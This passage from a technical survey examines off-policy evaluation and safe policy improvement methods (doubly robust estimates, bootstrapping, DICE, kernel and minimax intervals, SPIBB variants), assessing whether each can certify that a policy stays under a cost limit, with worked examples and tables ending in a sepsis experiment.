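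The first term comes from the randomness of collisions and doesn't depend on the model. The second depends on the model's error. With correct probabilities, all the models below give a doubly robust estimate that averages 0.11:

| Cost model | Prediction for fast | Prediction for slow | Model's own estimate | Variance of doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.149 |
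| Fast as safe as slow | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.164 |
| Zero everywhere (ordinary weighting) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |
| Maximum cost everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Fast always collides, slow never | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.578 |

If the model predicts the maximum cost M everywhere, the estimate in the fourth row becomes M − w(M − c), the weighted shortfall from the section on bounds.

### An exact bound, at a price

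If the probabilities are correct and the model is fitted on separate data, the doubly robust values are independent and unbiased. Jiang and Li point out that Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to these values, and so does the empirical Bernstein bound. A bad model widens the bound but does not invalidate it.

The gain can be small. With 2,000 decisions, the accurate model lowers the empirical Bernstein bound from 0.144 to 0.142, but setting aside 400 of those decisions to fit the model raises the bound to 0.147. An analyst who has already set aside data for a policy search can fit the model on the same data, since the model and the policy need not be independent.

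In long episodes, a doubly robust value can be far below zero as well as far above it, because a large weight multiplies the model's error in either direction. Truncation and betting, the exact methods that don't require a bound on the largest weight, need values with a known lower bound. They work with the shortfall, but generally not once a better cost model replaces the constant M.

### Several decisions

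Jiang and Li extend the estimate by treating each decision as a one-decision problem whose cost includes everything that follows. Starting from zero after the last decision and working backwards,

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ × (cₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)),

where wₜ is the ratio for decision t alone. If Dₜ₊₁ is unbiased for the remaining cost, the one-decision argument shows that Dₜ is too, so D₁ is unbiased for the whole episode. With Q̂ = 0 this is per-decision importance weighting.

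A good Q̂ removes the variance from the logging policy's random choice of actions. The variance from random costs and next states remains, multiplied by the squared weights. In the fast/slow example with 50 decisions, per-decision weighting needed about 65,000 episodes to bring the approximate bound to the limit. A perfect cost model reduces this only to about 28,000.

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, extend the previous section's lower bounds on variance to continuous states and to costs at every decision. Without the Markov property, no well-behaved estimator can do better than this in large samples. If the Markov property holds and the occupancy ratios are bounded, the lower bound grows at most quadratically with the horizon. In the example, about 250 decisions, or five episodes of 50, would then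 be enough.

Their estimator reaches the lower bound for the Markov case. It splits the log into parts and leaves out each part in turn, learning the occupancy ratios and Q̂ on the other parts and computing the doubly robust estimate on the one left out. It then averages these estimates. Because the errors in the ratios and Q̂ multiply, each can shrink slowly. With 10,000 episodes, for example, errors of 10% in both contribute about 1% to the error of the estimate. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product becomes negligible compared with the sampling error.

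*Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) also assumes that the environment follows the same rules at every moment. The error then shrinks with the total number of decisions, not just the number of episodes, so a single long record can be enough.

These results support only approximate certificates. Kallus and Uehara prove a finite-sample error bound for the version with product weights, but the bound contains unspecified constants. Double robustness also offers less protection here than it seems to. In the brake example, leaving out the temperature makes both the occupancy ratio and the cost model wrong, and combining them still gives 0.08. The recursive estimate with product weights gives the correct value, 0.16.

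### Weighted doubly robust and MAGIC

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, accept some bias to lower the mean squared error. Their weighted doubly robust estimate divides each weight by the sum of the weights at the same time step, instead of by n. Like other self-normalized estimates, it starts near the old policy's cost and converges to the new policy's as the log grows. In their simulations, it always had a lower error than the other estimates that use importance weights throughout the episode. Its error also kept falling in a test where the learned model converged to the wrong environment and the purely model-based estimate stopped improving. But when the model was accurate, the model alone did better, because large weights in the doubly robust estimate magnified the randomness that even a good model can't predict.

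MAGIC, their second estimator, combines the two. It computes a series of estimates that use importance weights for the first j decisions and the model for the rest, with a different j for each, then takes the weighted average that minimizes estimated variance plus squared bias. It estimates the bias of each as its distance from a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate. MAGIC usually matched or beat the better of the two methods it combines, and it beat both when only the early observations were incomplete.

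For a cost limit, the weakness of this way of measuring bias is that MAGIC relies on the model most when the model's errors are hardest to detect. With little data, the interval is wide, so most model-based estimates fall inside it and MAGIC treats their bias as zero. Both estimators converge to the true cost but are biased at any finite sample size, so the usual exact bounds on an average don't apply to them.

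### Bootstrapping with models

Hanna and colleagues turn such estimates into approximate bounds by bootstrapping whole episodes. One version fits a new model to each resample and simulates the target policy in that model. The other uses the weighted doubly robust estimate with a single model fitted to the full log.

In mountain car and in a task of steering a point around cliffs, both versions gave useful 95% lower bounds on reward with less data than earlier bootstrap methods, and their error rates were generally near or below 5%. In the cliff task, Hanna and colleagues also fitted a deliberately wrong kind of model, with squares and cubes of the position and velocity but no linear terms. The model-based bound quickly settled at a value that was too low, which was only conservative, but an error in the other direction would have made it unsafe. The bootstrap can't detect this error, because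 every resample uses the same wrong kind of model and the estimates get closer together as the log grows. The weighted doubly robust version recovered with more data, although at first it did worse than weighting without a model.

Hanna and colleagues note that the estimator's bias towards the old policy is harmless when the question is whether the new policy improves on the old one. With a fixed cost limit, however, the bias can make a dangerous policy's estimated cost fall below the limit. They recommend exact importance-sampling bounds when safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data.

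### Synthetic episodes

A generative model can produce as many episodes as the analyst wants, and adding them to the log makes an interval look very precise. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried this in four settings, including a sepsis simulator and hospital records. In the sepsis simulator, the ordinary importance-sampling interval was 1.58 wide and contained the true value. Adding synthetic episodes shrank the width to 0.008, and the interval no longer contained the true value.

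Their remedy for average performance, DR-PPI, fits the generator on half of the log and uses it to simulate the target policy. It then adds a correction computed on the other half, which is the average difference between the weighted real returns and simulated returns from the same starting states, and repeats the process with the halves swapped. Its intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of repetitions, against a target of 95%. The guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and does not account for the bias from capping large weights, although they cap them in practice.

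The correction also weights the real return but not the simulated one, so the generator can remove only the variation between starting states. If every episode starts in the same state, as in the fast/slow example, the simulated parts cancel on average and leave the ordinary importance-sampling estimate. This may be why DR-PPI's interval on the hospital records was no narrower than the one from importance sampling alone.

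A second method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for a particular starting state. Its theorem holds for finite samples, but with an error term that depends on the environment's unknown smoothness. The theorem also concerns the difference between one real and one simulated return, not the average difference. Suppose a policy causes a collision costing 100 in 2% of episodes, and the simulator never produces a collision. A 95% band for a single difference can then contain only zero, although the average cost is 2. CP-Gen therefore can't certify a limit on rare, severe harms.

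### World models for language-model agents

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that importance weights for agents that act by writing text spanned up to 30 orders of magnitude. The paper's alternative, ADWM, learns from logs of other agents to generate the environment's next response as a vector of numbers. The new agent reads a translation of this vector and chooses an action, the model generates the next response, and another component predicts the reward.

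ADWM's estimated ranking of policies had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking across six comparisons on tasks such as web shopping and question answering. Five of the comparisons had only five policies each, mostly made by mixing different amounts of random action into an agent's behavior. Liu, Xiong and colleagues state that they measured ranking, not the accuracy of the estimated values, and have no bound on the total error. ADWM therefore gives no certificate, since even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether any policy is below a cost limit.

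ADWM's value estimates are harder to trust because it steers the simulated responses towards situations in which the agent's likely actions resemble those in the log. Real environments respond to the action taken, whatever policy chose it, so this steering would bias the estimate even if the learned model were perfect. The steering did help with ranking, and without it the correlation on the shopping task fell from 0.90 to 0.30. Liu, Xiong and colleagues propose using ADWM to rank agents offline and then running only the most promising ones in the real environment, which for a dangerous task would still mean running an uncertified agent.

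## Confidence intervals from Bellman equations

The cost-to-go and the occupancy ratio each satisfy an equation that links one decision to the next. Several methods use these equations to compute a confidence interval for a policy's cost without multiplying importance weights over time. But the analyst has to choose a class of functions and assume that it contains the true cost-to-go or the true ratio. If that assumption is false, the interval can be narrow and still miss the policy's true cost.

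### Two equations for the same cost

The Bellman equation works backwards from the end of the episode. The expected remaining cost after an action is the cost of that action plus the expected remaining cost from wherever it leads:

Qₜ(s,a) = c(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) × π(a′|s′) × Qₜ₊₁(s′,a′).

Averaging Q₁ over the starting states and the target policy's first actions gives C(π). The twin equation works forwards. If dₜ(s,a) is the probability that the target policy is in state s and takes action a at moment t, then

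dₜ₊₁(s′,a′) = π(a′|s′) × Σ p(s′|s,a) × dₜ(s,a),

and multiplying each probability by its cost and adding up gives C(π) again.

In the brake example, an episode has two decisions and ends in a collision only if both are fast. Calculating forwards, we find that the new policy heats the brakes in 40% of episodes and goes fast on hot brakes in 40% of those, so 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of episodes end in a collision. Calculating backwards, we start with the expected cost once the brakes are hot, which is 0.4, and multiply it by the 0.4 probability that the new policy heats them, which also gives 0.16.

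Both equations use the target policy's action probabilities, which the analyst knows, and one step of the environment at a time. The log therefore only has to supply single steps (state, action, cost, next state), and the methods don't multiply probability ratios over an episode. Most of them also don't need the logged action probabilities, so they replace one of the six premises with the Markov property.

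Many of the papers discount future costs, so that episodes can go on forever. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021) note in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* that a fixed horizon fits the same framework if the state includes the time.

The forward equation also gives a test for a proposed occupancy ratio ω. Write f(s,π) for the average of a function f over the target policy's actions in state s. For the true ratio and any f,

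Σₜ E[ωₜ(s,a) × (fₜ(s,a) − fₜ₊₁(s′,π))] = E[f₁(s₁,π)],

where E averages over the log on the left and over starting states on the right. The terms on the left cancel in pairs, leaving only the first. Methods in the DICE family (for distribution correction estimation), such as DualDICE, GenDICE and GradientDICE, search for a ratio that passes this test for many functions f at once. COptiDICE uses the same idea to learn a policy under a cost limit.

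These searches work only if the test functions are rich enough to expose every wrong ratio. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, instead apply the forward equation repeatedly and refit the ratio each time, which requires only that the function class contain the true ratio. Where the log lacks some of the target policy's actions, their method counts only the rewards earned before the first missing action. This gives a cautious lower bound for rewards. A cost limit requires an upper bound, so the analyst would have to apply the method to the amount by which each cost falls below its maximum.

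### Sampling error and approximation error

Let C∞ be the value that a method would settle on if the log were endless. The error of an estimate then has two parts:

Ĉ − C(π) = (Ĉ − C∞) + (C∞ − C(π)).

The sampling error, Ĉ − C∞, comes from the finite log and shrinks as the log grows. The approximation error, C∞ − C(π), comes from the choice of functions, and more data from the same policy won't remove it. Most of the intervals below account for only the sampling error.

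Suppose the log records the brake temperature, but the analyst's functions depend only on the time and the action. Fitted Q evaluation then converges to 0.08, but the true cost is 0.16, above the limit of 0.15. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error is about 0.011, so the true cost is seven standard errors above the estimate. A 95% upper bound that accounts only for sampling error is about 0.099 with 1,000 episodes and 0.082 with 100,000.

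### Bootstrapping fitted Q evaluation

Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, compute an interval as follows:

1. Run fitted Q evaluation on the K logged episodes to get an estimate Ĉ.
2. Draw K whole episodes from the log with replacement and refit to get Ĉ*.
3. Repeat step 2 many times (they used 100) and record the differences Ĉ* − Ĉ.
4. Subtract the upper and lower percentiles of those differences from Ĉ to get the two ends of the interval.

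The bootstrap resamples whole episodes because steps within an episode depend on each other. In cliff walking, a small grid with a penalty for falling off one edge, resampling single steps distorted the estimate of the error.

The interval's coverage approaches the intended level as the log grows if the episodes are independent, the log varies enough to fit every feature, and the function class satisfies Bellman completeness. Hao and colleagues prove this for functions that are linear in known features. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to smooth classes that include neural networks, but still assumes completeness, which the temperature-blind class violates.

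In cliff walking with an undiscounted cost and a near-optimal target policy, the bootstrap intervals were much narrower than intervals built from importance weights and an exact inequality, and nearly as narrow as the best possible. With only 10 episodes, the bootstrap intervals were too narrow, and Hao and colleagues recommend using more than 50.

In *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) argue that the plain bootstrap should be expected to give intervals that are too narrow. If the log contains a single step, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. In larger logs, the resamples still vary less than fresh logs would. On a simulated frozen lake, with fewer than 50 episodes, the intervals contained the true value far less often than intended.

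Their proof also requires a strong form of support, meaning that every state and action the target policy reaches must have at least some fixed probability of appearing in the log. A limit on the occupancy ratio isn't enough. The support condition almost never holds when states or actions are continuous.

They propose two remedies. The first adds two copies of every logged step, raising the reward in one and lowering it in the other by a quarter of the rewards' standard deviation. On the frozen lake, this brought interval coverage close to the intended level, usually slightly above it. But if a log contains no collisions, its costs have zero standard deviation, so this method adds no noise. The second remedy is regularization, which pulls the fitted functions towards a default where data are scarce. For a cost limit, this would be dangerous if the default were zero cost. The interval is also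 valid only for the regularized value, not the true one, and some of their intervals for a simulated running robot missed the true value.

The interval can also be too narrow when costs are rare. Its upper end lies as far above the original estimate Ĉ as the lowest resampled estimates lie below it. If estimated costs can't be negative, that distance is at most Ĉ, so the upper end can't exceed 2Ĉ. But when a log from the target policy itself contains a single collision, the true collision rate could be 4.7 times the estimate at the 95% confidence level.

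### Regenerating episodes from a fitted model

Wang, Li and colleagues (September 2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, replaced resampling with simulation. They estimate the environment's probabilities by counting, simulate new logs by running the behavior policy in the estimated environment, and re-evaluate the target policy on each simulated log. This lets the analyst use fragments of episodes. The guarantee is again approximate, and it requires support and a finite number of states and actions.

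In a small environment whose rules change over time, the method's 95% intervals from 100 episodes had an average width of 1.36 and contained the true value in 93% of repetitions. Resampling whole episodes gave intervals with an average width of 1.53 that contained the true value in 92% of repetitions.

Cliff walking is closer to a safety problem, because a fall costs 50 and any other move costs 1. The target policy was near-optimal, and the log came from a version of it that sometimes acted at random. Each cell gives the interval coverage and average width of nominal 95% intervals over 100 repetitions:

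| Logged episodes | Resampling episodes | Resampling single steps | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93%, 944 | 99%, 2,370 | 72%, 687 |
| 100 | 99%, 67 | 100%, 264 | 86%, 96 |
| 200 | 94%, 5.6 | 90%, 5.5 | 88%, 5.6 |
| 500 | 93%, 3.5 | 95%, 3.5 | 95%, 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94%, 2.5 | 95%, 2.5 | 94%, 2.5 |

These figures don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their method consistently outperforms resampling episodes when samples are small and the log comes from another policy. With 50 episodes, the model-based interval missed the true value 28% of the time, and with 100 it was less reliable and wider on average. An interval several hundred units wide would be too wide to certify a policy anyway. With 500 or more episodes, the choice of method hardly matters.

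These intervals are also two-sided, but a certificate requires only the upper bound. Even with 95% coverage, the true cost could be above the upper bound every time the interval misses it.

### CoinDICE

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) computes a confidence interval with two optimizations, one for each end, instead of refitting on many resamples. It considers every way of reweighting the logged steps that stays within a small divergence of equal weights. For each reweighting, the forward equation determines an occupancy ratio and so a value for the target policy. The interval runs from the smallest of these values to the largest.

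In the fast/slow example with one decision per episode and 2,000 logged decisions, CoinDICE gets its 95% upper bound by raising the weight of fast collisions by about 15% and of slow collisions by about 7%, while slightly lowering the weight of safe decisions. This raises the estimated cost from 0.11 to 0.124, which is still low enough for the policy to pass. But in the earlier example, 82% of logs contained no collision, and for each of those logs CoinDICE, like the bootstrap, would give an upper bound of zero.

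The size of the allowed divergence comes from a large-sample theorem that assumes independent steps and a unique solution to the optimization. Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, but it contains unspecified constants. Even ignoring those constants and with the simplest possible function classes, the allowed divergence must be about 100 times as large at 2,000 steps, which makes the interval roughly ten times as wide. Their experiments use the large-sample version.

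CoinDICE repeated each test 200 times on a two-armed bandit, a frozen lake task and a taxi task with 2,000 states. Its interval coverage was closer to the intended level than that of bounds based on importance weights, and its intervals were narrower. The test on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, used neural networks and 25 episodes. It measured coverage against the median estimate from a large ensemble of networks trained on logged data, not against the arm's true performance, which excludes approximation error from the test. Coverage still suffered, and CoinDICE attributes this to the difficulty of solving the optimization.

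Approximation error in CoinDICE can make the estimated cost too high, which is the safe direction for certifying a cost limit. Dai and colleagues enforce the forward equation only for a chosen set of features. Dropping some of its constraints can only raise the largest value that satisfies the rest, so the resulting value is never below the true one. The same error would be optimistic for a reward. In the brake example, features that ignore temperature would allow every fast second decision to happen on hot brakes, which gives a cost of 0.4. This requires a ratio that can depend on temperature. If the ratio also ignores temperature, the computed cost is 0.08.

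### Kernel Bellman intervals

Instead of perturbing the data, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, search over cost-to-go functions. For a candidate Q, each logged step has a residual

Rᵢ = cᵢ + Q(s′ᵢ,π) − Q(sᵢ,aᵢ).

For the true Q, the residuals average zero at every state and action. Their squares do not, because costs and next states are random, so a small sum of squares is the wrong thing to look for. The method instead multiplies pairs of residuals, weighted by a kernel K that measures how similar the two situations are:

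L(Q) = (1/n²) × ΣᵢΣⱼ Rᵢ × K(i,j) × Rⱼ.

The analyst keeps every Q in the chosen class with L(Q) ≤ λ and reports the highest policy cost among them. The threshold λ comes from a concentration inequality, chosen so that the true Q exceeds it, meaning L(Q) > λ, with probability at most δ. If the class contains the true Q, the reported maximum is therefore at least the true cost with probability at least 1 − δ.

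It can also be very loose. With 2,000 decisions in the fast/slow example and a kernel that treats two decisions as similar only if the actions match, the 2020 threshold gives an upper bound of 0.62, compared with 0.165 from Hoeffding's inequality. The threshold applies to a squared quantity, so the margin shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/4). The 2021 paper by Feng and colleagues uses an inequality for martingales (sequences whose next change averages zero given the past) and reports intervals about ten times tighter than earlier ones. A standard martingale inequality gives an upper bound of 0.24 in the fast/slow example. The policy still fails, but the example is a one-decision problem, where importance weighting works best.

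The 2021 version doesn't require independent episodes. The behavior policy can be unknown, change over time, and react to anything that has happened, as long as each outcome still follows the environment's probabilities for the recorded state and action. An icy week would violate this condition if the log didn't record the ice.

Kernel intervals handle missing data better than the bootstrap or CoinDICE. In the example where the logs contain almost no fast decisions, nothing rules out a function that assigns fast decisions the maximum cost, so the upper bound is at least 0.9 and the dangerous policy fails certification. A restrictive function class can remove this protection by extrapolating from slow decisions to fast ones.

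Feng, Ren and colleagues found that using fewer features gave tighter intervals on two simulated control tasks, but they warn that it also raises the risk of leaving out the true function. The analyst must also limit the size of the functions in the class without knowing the size of the true one.

The brake example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the kernel uses temperature but the candidate functions don't. With the martingale threshold and typical logs, the upper bound falls below the limit of 0.15 at about 5,000 episodes, although the true cost is 0.16. It keeps falling until about 9,800 episodes, when the test rejects every function in the class and the analyst first gets a warning. The analyst gets no warning if the log doesn't record temperature.

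### Minimax value intervals

Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, measure the approximation error itself. They assume exact averages, as if the log were endless, and ask how wrong the functions could make the answer. For a ratio w and a cost-to-go q, let

L(w,q) = q(s₁,π) + E[w(s,a) × (c + q(s′,π) − q(s,a))],

with the last term added up over the decisions in an episode. This is the doubly robust estimate with an occupancy ratio, so L equals the true cost if either w or q is correct.

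If the class of q contains the true q, then for any fixed w, the largest L over that class is at least C(π) and the smallest is at most C(π). The range depends on w, so the analyst takes the lowest upper end and the highest lower end across the choices of w. If only the class of w contains the true w, the same argument works with q and w swapped.

If the classes are suitably convex, the two constructions give the same two numbers in reverse order. An analyst who uses the smaller number as the lower bound therefore has a valid interval if either class is correct, even without knowing which one is. The interval's width measures how badly the other class fits.

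In the brake example, let each class contain a function that ignores temperature, and add the correct function to one class, to both or to neither:

| Correct function included | Minimax value interval | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| In both classes | 0.16 to 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Only in the cost-to-go class | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Only in the ratio class | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.16 |
| In neither | 0.08 to 0.08 | 0.16 |

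In the last row, the interval misses the true cost but would still certify the policy as within the limit. Its width is zero because both classes leave out the same thing. This is likely in practice, since analysts often use the same features for both classes.

A certificate would also have to allow for sampling error. Jiang and Huang show how to add an exact allowance for it, but say that such allowances are usually too loose to be practical, and they use the bootstrap in their experiments. With the bootstrap, the combined interval covers both kinds of error only approximately, and only if one of the two classes is correct. An analyst can try richer classes, and if the interval changes, the narrower one was not trustworthy. An unchanged interval could still be wrong, because the classes may share an omission.

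## Safe policy improvement with guarantees on both reward and cost

The intervals of the previous section judge a policy that someone has already proposed. Safe policy improvement builds the guarantee into the search for a policy instead, and usually compares the result with the baseline, the policy now in use. The typical promise is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(π) ≥ R(b) − ζ and C(π) ≤ C(b) + ζ,

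where b is the baseline, which also produced the log, and ζ is a tolerated loss.

### No worse than the baseline, or under the limit

A policy can be no worse than the baseline and still break the cost limit d, or respect the limit and still be worse than the baseline. In the fast/slow example, a policy that goes fast with probability p costs 0.05 + 0.15p per decision, and the limit is 0.15:

| Baseline goes fast | Baseline's cost | New policy goes fast | New policy's cost | No worse than baseline | Within the limit |
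|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.11 | no | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.7 | 0.155 | yes | no |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.125 | yes | yes |

An algorithm that guarantees only improvement could approve the policy in the second row.

The relative guarantee implies the absolute one when C(b) + ζ ≤ d. The average logged cost estimates C(b) directly. If the baseline's cost is 0.08, any guarantee with ζ of 0.07 or less would keep the new policy within the limit, but a ζ that small is hard to achieve.

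### Changing the policy only where the log has enough data

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced an algorithm known as SPIBB. (The bootstrapping here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling the log.) It works as follows:

1. Count how often each state and action occur together in the log, and fit a model of the environment from the same counts.
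2. Wherever the count is below a threshold N, copy the baseline's probability for that action.
3. In each state, give the remaining probability to the best of the well-observed actions, judged by the fitted model.
4. Recompute the values of the actions under the new policy and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the baseline takes three actions in some state with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third appears only four times in the log. The new policy keeps the third action's probability at 0.1 and puts the remaining 0.9 on whichever of the other two looks better. The algorithm needs the baseline's probabilities, though *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the guarantees to a baseline estimated from the log.

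Laroche and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)) − (estimated gain),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible absolute value of a policy, and γ is the discount per step. The bound rests on the accuracy of the fitted model, not on one policy's estimate, so the algorithm can search and certify on the same log. High Confidence Policy Improvement has to split the log instead. For a fixed V, the number of visits needed grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which plays the part of the horizon. This is far slower than the exponential growth that importance weighting can require.

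But the bound is very loose at practical values of N. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as N = 20 in a gridworld with 25 states and four actions. With γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and returns between 0 and 1, the bound then permits a loss of about 128, minus an estimated gain of at most 1.

SPIBB did much better in the experiment than its theorem guarantees. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions, the worst 1% of SPIBB's runs generally averaged at least the baseline's score, except when N was low and the log held only ten episodes. Choosing the best policy in the fitted model improved the average but often gave catastrophic policies, even with large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the log only once or twice, and the search relied on those few outcomes. For comparison, Laroche and colleagues ran High Confidence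 Policy Improvement at δ = 0.9. This setting performed best of those they tried, but it nominally permits failure nine times in ten.

A variant of SPIBB lets the new policy lower the baseline's probability for a rarely logged action but not raise it. The variant has no guarantee, yet it did better than the original in most of the tests. This advantage may not carry over to safety problems. If the rarely logged action is emergency braking, a few unlucky outcomes could lead the algorithm to remove it from the policy.

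### Tighter bounds from counts

The term 2^S in the formula allows for errors in the probabilities of all possible next states at once, so the required N grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by rewriting each move as a chain of yes-or-no questions, first whether it leads to state 1, then, if not, whether it leads to state 2, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so 2^S is replaced by 2² = 4. The questions add artificial states, but these enter only through the logarithm, which becomes ln(8S²A²/δ). The algorithm doesn't change, because the rewriting is used only in the proof.

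For 100 states, four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million visits to each state and action that the policy may change. The new formula requires about 21 million, and a version based on the beta distribution requires about 16 million. Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are still infeasible. In practice they also set N by hand, and use their formulas to find smaller thresholds with the same nominal guarantee. In the gridworld, the beta version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as the original needed.

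*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) takes a more direct approach. It considers every environment M that the data leave plausible and looks for the policy with the best worst-case improvement:

maximize over π the minimum over M of [R(π, M) − R(b, M)].

The baseline scores zero here, so the solution scores at least zero. If the true environment is among the plausible ones, the solution is no worse than the baseline. Uncertainty that affects both policies equally cancels out of the difference. The problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact algorithm is known. Laroche and colleagues report that the approximate version's safety test failed every time in their experiments.

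Worst-case reward is computationally much easier to maximize than worst-case improvement, but maximizing it can make a policy avoid anything uncertain. In the same gridworld, the resulting policies stayed in the centre, where the log had the most data, instead of heading for the goal.

### A budget for small changes

SPIBB treats 19 visits and 21 visits very differently if N is 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the threshold with a budget. For each state, the new policy must satisfy

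Σ e(s,a) × |π(a|s) − b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s,a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the count. Suppose the error bounds are 0.2 for fast and 0.1 for slow, and ε is 0.03. Moving probability x from slow to fast uses up 0.3x of the budget, so the new policy can go fast with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, but no more often.

This version, Soft-SPIBB, often performs better than SPIBB. However, Wienhöft and colleagues, citing *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), note that its guarantees depend on an assumption that rarely holds. The extension to several costs uses a simpler theorem that requires only the budget and one further condition.

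### Several rewards and costs

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, treat each cost as a negative reward and let the user choose weights for the different rewards. Because a weighted sum can trade collisions for speed, they also add a separate condition for each reward. In every state, the algorithm chooses action probabilities that

- maximize the weighted sum of the estimated action values,
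- stay within the Soft-SPIBB budget, and
- have an average estimated advantage over the baseline of at least zero for every reward and cost separately.

An action's advantage is how much better it is than the baseline's average behavior in that state. The objective and the conditions are linear or can be made linear, so a standard linear program can solve the problem one state at a time.

The third condition can leave little room for improvement. If going fast always earns more and causes more collisions, any change in speed worsens either reward or cost, so the baseline is the only admissible policy. To improve on a baseline that goes fast with probability 0.2, the algorithm would need another option, such as a moderate speed that earns more than the baseline's average and causes fewer than 0.08 collisions. Because the condition applies state by state, the algorithm also can't accept slightly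 more risk at one junction in exchange for much less at another.

The guarantee follows from the difference between two policies' values, which is the sum of the new policy's true advantages over the states it visits. The estimated advantage is never negative. The budget limits the error in that estimate to εV per state, where V is the largest possible value. Adding up the discounted steps multiplies this by 1/(1 − γ), so with probability at least 1 − δ the loss on every reward and cost is at most

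εV / (1 − γ).

Satija and colleagues derive their error bounds from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a probability over repeated draws of the log, as in the other certificates here. However, they describe it as a probability about the environment given the log.

With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, V is 1/0.05 = 20, and the permitted loss is 0.1 × 20 / 0.05 = 40. All values lie between −20 and 20, so no policy could lose more than 40, and the guarantee rules nothing out. To limit the loss to 1, ε would have to be 0.0025. In the gridworld experiments, γ was 0.99, and the smallest of the three fixed values of ε was 0.01. Even with that ε, the guarantee allows the discounted cost of stepping into pits to rise by 100, which is more than the 87 an agent would incur by spending all 200 steps in pits.

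### Turning the comparison into a limit

In a remark, Satija and colleagues explain how to guarantee an absolute limit as well. Written for costs, the fitted model gives

C(π) ≤ C(b) + [Ĉ(π) − Ĉ(b)] + ξ,

where the bracket is the estimated change in cost and ξ allows for the model's error. The analyst replaces C(b) with an upper bound computed from the logged costs, approves the policy if the total is at most d, and otherwise returns No Solution Found.

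In the fast/slow example with 2,000 logged decisions, the baseline's average cost is 0.08 and the estimated change is 0.03. The calculation applies Hoeffding's inequality at δ/3 to each of three quantities, the baseline's cost and the collision rate at each of the two speeds. This adds 0.032 for the baseline and 0.021 for the change, so the upper bound is 0.163 and the answer is No Solution Found. Hoeffding's inequality applied to importance weights gave almost the same bound, 0.165. For long episodes, the model-based method avoids multiplying importance weights, but the general formula for ξ has the same looseness as the SPIBB bound. Satija and colleagues' experiments test only the comparison with the baseline.

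### Gridworld and sepsis experiments

The gridworld had 100 cells, with pits scattered at random. The reward favoured reaching the goal quickly, and the cost counted steps in pits. Satija and colleagues compared their method with an importance-sampling alternative on 100 random grids, with 12 combinations of user weights and baseline quality, and logs of 10 to 2,000 episodes. Both methods made reward or cost worse than the baseline in fewer than 10% of runs, as intended. Optimizing only the weighted sum of reward and cost failed often at every log size. Le and colleagues' method, which compares a point estimate with the limit, also failed often when data were scarce.

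With tuned settings, Multi-Objective SPIBB improved on the baseline more than the alternative did with the same amount of data. But the tuning used the true environment of one grid to discard settings that proved unsafe, which an analyst with only logged data can't do. With more than 17 rewards and costs, both methods mostly returned the baseline.

The sepsis experiment used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients, with patient states divided into 750 groups and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Each treatment that occurred fewer than ten times in the training data for the patient's current state added a cost of 10. The table gives results when the user places weight only on survival. DR and WDR are the doubly robust and weighted doubly robust estimates. A lower rare-treatment cost is better.

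| Policy | Survival score, DR | Rare-treatment cost, DR | Rare-treatment cost, WDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (baseline) | 64.78 | 13.58 | 13.58 |
| Best survival score in the fitted model | 97.68 | 27.64 | 27.84 |
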